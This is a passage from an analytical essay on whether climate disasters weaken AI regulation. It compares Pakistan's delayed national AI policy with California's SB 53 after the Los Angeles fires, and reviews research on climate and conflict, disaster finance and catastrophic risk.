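The long delay came afterwards. In August 2024, The Friday Times' *Pakistan's AI Aspirations* described an "uncomfortable silence" since the ministry had asked for comments. ProPakistani's *IT Ministry’s National AI Policy Still in Draft Phase With Zero Progress* (2024) reported that consultation was still pending that October. Officials then told a parliamentary committee that the policy would be ready by the end of February 2025, according to ProPakistani's *Pakistan’s First AI Policy Will Be Ready by End of February* (2025). The cabinet approved it five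 months after that date, on 30 July 2025 (Dawn's *Federal cabinet approves National AI Policy 2025*), when monsoon rains were already causing that year's floods.

Approval came 26 months after the draft. None of these reports attributes the delay to the floods, and Pakistan had other reasons to be slow. A caretaker government ran the country from August 2023 until after the February 2024 election. The ministry was also evidently slow with digital laws in normal times. The same committee complained about delays to a data protection bill that the ministry had first drafted in 2018, four years before the floods.

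Approval led to little action. Dawn's *Implementation of AI policy falters months after approval* (February 2026) gave two reasons. Officials thought the planned AI Council, which was to oversee the policy, was too bureaucratic and had too few AI experts, and none of the provinces had replied to a request for their views. The 2025 floods could have contributed to the lack of replies, since provincial officials manage much of the relief, but more than three-quarters of the damage was in Punjab, and the other provinces had not replied either.

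IANS's *Pakistan lacks resources, mechanisms to achieve its ambitious AI plans* (2026) reports that the council still did not exist in September 2026. The source is weak because IANS is an Indian news agency repeating another outlet's criticism of Pakistan, but the report is consistent with Dawn's earlier account. Funding has also been slow to arrive. Dunya News' *Pakistan plans Rs283b AI ecosystem programme* (2026) reports that the government proposed 185 million rupees for the first year of a 283 billion rupee programme, less than 0.1% of the total.

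A tight budget may well explain that small sum, and floods make the budget tighter. This is the most plausible link between climate stress and AI policy in Pakistan, but no published account demonstrates it.

The policy is also a poor measure of regulation because most of it promotes AI. The policy promises to train 200,000 people a year and to create an AI fund and a national computing grid, according to the Ministry of IT and Telecom's *The Federal Cabinet has officially approved the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2025*. One of its six parts covers security, data protection and transparency. A separate bill to regulate AI entered the Senate in September 2024 and was still in committee when Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) described it. Even if floods had delayed the policy, much of what they held up would have been scholarships and start-up funding.

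### The Los Angeles fires and SB 53

On 7 January 2025, fires broke out around Los Angeles that killed at least 30 people and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. World Weather Attribution estimated that climate change had made the dangerous fire weather about 35% more likely. The insurer Munich Re put the losses at $53 billion, while an early estimate by UCLA economists went as high as $164 billion.

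California's economy produces about $4.1 trillion a year, so these estimates are between 1.3% and 4% of its GDP. The damage from Pakistan's 2022 floods was 4% of Pakistan's GDP. At the upper estimate, the two disasters were about equally large relative to the economies they hit, but they differed in who paid. Insurers covered around $40 billion of the losses in Los Angeles. Within weeks, the state legislature approved $2.5 billion for the response and recovery, less than 1% of the state's annual budget. California faced a budget shortfall of about $12 billion that spring, but Governor Gavin Newsom blamed it mainly on health care costs and federal tariffs.

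State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, a bill on frontier AI, in the same month as the fires. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

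Exactly one year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator. He then asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI, and they finished their report in June 2025, while Los Angeles was still clearing debris. SB 53 drew on that report. California enacted its frontier AI law in the year of the fires, after failing to enact one the year before, but the fires are unlikely to have helped. AI companies had opposed the 2024 bill much more fiercely, and SB 53 required less of them.

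The fires did put pressure on the city government. In April 2025, the mayor of Los Angeles proposed more than 1,600 layoffs to close a budget gap of nearly $1 billion, which came from legal payouts, pay rises and weak revenue as well as the fires. But the city doesn't regulate frontier AI. Disasters often harm local governments most, while national or state governments write technology law.

SB 53 creates a more direct connection by requiring developers to send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires. If a serious AI incident happened during a major fire, the agency would have to deal with both. It might cope, because the two jobs need different staff. But its leaders would have less time for each, and a warning that seemed technical or uncertain could wait too long.

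### The limits of two cases

California's example disproves the claim that a major climate disaster always prevents a government from regulating AI, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Without the fires, legislators might have spent more time on the bill or given the state more money to enforce it, though nobody can observe what would have happened in 2025 without them.

Pakistan's delay in approving an AI policy seems to have come mostly from elections, disagreements over a committee and slow policymaking that predated the 2022 floods. The country approved the policy in 2025, and the dates alone could suggest that the floods caused the delay.

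Pakistan and California also differ in wealth, debt, insurance, politics and the purpose of their AI rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor. US states would make a better test because many of them consider AI bills every year, and hurricanes hit some and miss others largely by chance. A researcher could compare how far similar bills got in states with and without a recent disaster, and how much staff and money each state later gave to enforcement. Finding no difference would also be useful if the sample were large enough to detect a modest effect.

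### Climate and conflict

Researchers have studied unrest much more than AI regulation. *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel, 2013), the source of the best-known estimate, combined 60 studies. Most of them compared the same place in hotter and cooler, or wetter and drier, periods, which keeps lasting differences between countries, such as wealth, from distorting the results. For each standard deviation of change towards heat or extreme rainfall (roughly the difference between an ordinary year and an unusual one), violence between individuals rose by 4% and conflict between groups by 14%. Their 2015 review, *Climate and Conflict*, gave lower estimates for the effects of heat, at 2.4% and 11.3%.

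In *One effect to rule them all?*, Halvard Buhaug and 25 co-authors (2014) criticised a companion review for its choice of studies and for pooling results on very different kinds of conflict. They found the evidence as a whole mixed and inconclusive. Hsiang and colleagues replied that the critics had made coding and statistical errors, and that correcting these restored the original result. Courtland Adams and colleagues (2018) raised a criticism that is harder to answer with better statistics. In *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research*, they found that researchers mostly study places that are already violent or easy to study. Peaceful places under the same climate stress get less attention, which can make the link between climate and conflict look more general than it is.

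For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues interviewed 11 experts from both sides at length, including Burke and Buhaug, and asked each for numerical estimates. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They considered poverty, a weak state, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence much more important. On average, they put the chance that climate would substantially increase conflict risk at 13% with 2°C of warming and 26% with 4°C.

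These are the judgements of a small panel of 11 people, but agreement between researchers who had publicly disagreed is stronger evidence than another pooled estimate. The panel also ranked weak government among the main reasons that climate stress turns violent. The effect of climate stress on violence should be smallest in rich, stable countries. Most of the evidence is about civil wars, riots and crime, and none of it measures whether a regulator does its job.

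### Public finance and political attention

Ilan Noy and Aekkanush Nualsri (2011), in *Fiscal storms*, followed the quarterly budgets of a large set of countries after natural disasters. Developed countries loosened their budgets to support their economies, while developing countries tended to cut spending and raise revenue when people most needed help. Pakistan in 2022 fits the pattern for developing countries well, whereas California could rely on insurers, federal aid and its own reserves.

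Even in rich countries, disasters cost governments more than they spend on relief. Tatyana Deryugina (2017), in *The Fiscal Cost of Hurricanes*, tracked US counties for a decade after a hurricane and found that ordinary payments, such as unemployment insurance and public medical spending, rose by more than the county received in disaster aid. These costs are spread over years and across a large national budget, so they are unlikely to force cuts to a small AI office. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies that test frontier models, costs roughly $100 million a year, about 4% of what California approved for the fires in January 2025.

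Extra funding does not easily increase political attention. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, 2007) examined whether the United States sent relief after about 5,000 disasters around the world. A disaster during the Olympic Games had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving relief. Sports news affects neither a disaster's severity nor the relief budget, so this is strong evidence that one subject can push another off the political agenda.

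A disaster could likely push AI off the agenda in the same way. The effect would probably be brief, though, because news coverage moves on within weeks and legislation takes months or years. It would matter most if the disaster came when a decision on AI could not wait.

### When disasters strengthen institutions

Hardship can also make people demand better government. In *Natural Disasters and Political Engagement* (2017), C. Christine Fair and colleagues found that after Pakistan's floods of 2010 and 2011, people in badly flooded areas voted at substantially higher rates in the next election than people in areas the floods had largely spared. The researchers suggest that citizens had learned from the fairly effective relief what the government could do for them. This is the opposite of the withdrawal from politics that one might expect, though higher turnout does not by itself improve a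 ministry.

Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, found that African countries tended to become more democratic after years of poor rainfall. They argue that people lose less by protesting during a recession, so rulers have to offer concessions. This complicates step four of the argument, because unrest sometimes improves a government. Unrest can also lead to a coup, and an average across countries does not rule out bad outcomes in some of them.

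Pakistan set up its national disaster agency after the 2005 earthquake. Its climate loan from the IMF now depends partly on better coordination between the federal government and the provinces when disasters strike. Poor coordination has also held up the country's AI policy, because provinces don't respond to the federal government. If the reform worked, it might help with subjects other than floods, although experience of joint flood response would not give provincial officials a reason to respond on AI.

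Repeated disasters could leave less time for such learning. By late July, the 2026 monsoon had killed more than 100 people in Pakistan in a month (ABC News, *Pakistan monsoon death toll tops 100 in a month*, 2026). A country that floods every summer may have time to rebuild but not to make the reforms it could make if floods were several years apart.

### The catastrophic-risk argument

Researchers who study catastrophic risk accept that a single flood rarely brings down a government, and worry more about many stresses at once. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper led by Luke Kemp, called for more research on the worst outcomes of climate change. Kemp (2023) makes the case in more detail in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*.

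Kemp argues that scientists have neglected high levels of warming. In a survey of 234 people who wrote reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), over 60% expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century, but less than 10% of the temperatures mentioned in the reports are that high. Kemp also thinks dangerous warming is more likely than most people realise, and gives an 18% chance that doubling greenhouse gas concentrations would cause 4.5°C or more. That figure looks too high, because the IPCC's likely range is 2.5°C to 4°C, which leaves about a 17% chance of exceeding even 4°C if warming is equally likely to fall above or below that range.

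The historical part of the argument is stronger. Droughts and small changes in climate appear to have contributed to the fall of dozens of states and empires, but many others survived similar stress. The Maya city of Caracol survived one drought with few signs of trouble but fell into lasting crisis during a similar one later. The main difference was apparently that war and inequality had weakened the city by then.

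For AI, this implies that climate stress would do most harm to governments already weakened by something else. AI itself might weaken them, through mass unemployment or widespread disinformation. Kemp also describes how one catastrophe can disable the defences against another, as when a war or pandemic stops a programme to cool the planet with reflective particles. A climate disaster could similarly interrupt the monitoring that an AI agreement relied on.

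The main objection is that nobody has good estimates of how large these effects are. Kemp concedes much of this, writing that chains of risk "still largely exist under a fog of uncertainty". The study Kemp considers perhaps the best used 41 papers to map the links between climate change, food shortages and societal collapse. Such a map can show that one event could lead to another without showing how often it does.

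A long chain of events also becomes less likely with each added step. The five steps from damage to weaker regulation have four transitions between them. If each transition had a 70% chance of occurring after the previous one, the chance of all four would be only 24%. Systems researchers would object that damage can spread along several routes at once, and here it could weaken regulation without causing unrest. That is a fair objection, but more routes also allow more ways to recover, such as foreign aid, insurance and reform. We can't tell from the structure alone which effect is larger.

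Some claims about the size of the effect are clearly too large. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated about a one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, so a factor that multiplied this risk by ten would make catastrophe certain. Ord's guess that great-power war might account for a tenth of all existential risk is a more sensible upper bound for climate stress. Governments in a warmer world will also probably be richer than today's, since in the DICE model warming takes only a small share of an economy that has grown several times over. But AI companies will be richer too, and regulators have to keep up with them.

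Small effects could still matter. Ord put the direct existential risk from climate change at one in a thousand. If climate stress raised the risk from AI from 10% to 10.1%, it would add as much risk as the direct effects do. No study of floods, budgets or conflict could detect such a small change, so people who agree about nearly all the evidence can still disagree about whether the indirect risk is important. Kemp rejects Ord's figures, arguing that "humanity's potential" depends on one's values and is too vague for anyone to measure a threat to it.

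### Who governs frontier AI

The evidence that climate stress weakens states is strongest for poor countries with a history of conflict, but a few rich states and China do most to govern frontier AI, because they have the leading developers, most of the compute or, in the EU's case, a large market. How well Pakistan's ministries work therefore has little effect on how OpenAI or Google tests a model.

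Poorer states matter more for international agreements. Pakistan has joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-led body with around fifty members, according to Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026). A treaty that limited the training of frontier models would eventually need inspectors, or at least honest reports, from any country where a large cluster could be built. Dawn found that companies were setting up data centres in Pakistan that no authority was responsible for overseeing. This gap isn't serious while the largest clusters are elsewhere, but it could become so if strict rules in rich countries made developers look for places with none.

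Climate stress could also affect AI through war. Pakistan and India both have nuclear weapons and share rivers that are vulnerable to drought and flood. A war between them would take up the attention of every major government, including those that oversee frontier AI. The conflict studies are of little use for estimating this risk because they mostly cover violence inside countries.

In rich states, disasters weaken the capacity to regulate AI mainly by taking up politicians' time. A hurricane season could occupy the White House and Congress in the weeks after a dangerous model appeared, though it would not bankrupt the United States. Strong institutions reduce this risk by letting a regulator act without waiting for politicians. But many AI safety measures are voluntary or depend on new legislation, so they still need politicians' attention.

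### When advanced AI arrives

The planet is warming by roughly 0.27°C a decade, which adds about 0.06°C by the end of 2028 and about 0.6°C by 2050. Whether future warming can affect the governance of advanced AI therefore depends heavily on when such AI arrives, and forecasters' estimates of that date differ by more than two decades.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its contributors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The median forecast for when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every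 mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events).

The two groups were forecasting different things, which may explain some of the gap. AI could transform research well before it beats good professionals at every desk job. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before much of this year's progress, so the earlier predicted dates deserve more weight now than they did then. But Kemp doubts that even superforecasters can predict geopolitical events more than a year ahead.

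The conflict research allows a rough estimate of how much the date matters. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel expected most inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. The estimate assumes that this warming is spread evenly over the 50 years from 2000 and that each standard deviation raises conflict between groups by 14%.

| Period | Added warming worldwide | Added risk of conflict between groups |
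|---|---|---|
| Now to the end of 2028 | 0.06°C | 1% to 2% |
| Now to 2050 | 0.6°C | 13% to 27% |

The percentages are increases relative to each place's existing risk, which is very low in most countries that govern frontier AI. They probably overstate the long-run effect, since people can adapt better to gradual warming than to a sudden hot year. They also don't account for any thresholds beyond which damage rises sharply, which are Kemp's main concern.

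If advanced AI arrives by 2028, cutting emissions now would make almost no difference to how well governments handle it. Today's climate would still matter, because it can already produce floods like Pakistan's and fires like those in Los Angeles. The useful precautions would be administrative and fairly cheap. Governments could give an AI regulator its own budget, let deputies act when ministers are busy, and send incident reports to people who don't also have to fight wildfires.

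Advanced AI will also need governing after it arrives. If it makes the world much richer or speeds up clean technology, governments may be better able to cope with the climate of 2050, as long as they still control the AI. If governments agreed to slow AI down for a decade or two, they would have to maintain that agreement as warming continued, through many more disasters than they would face before 2028.
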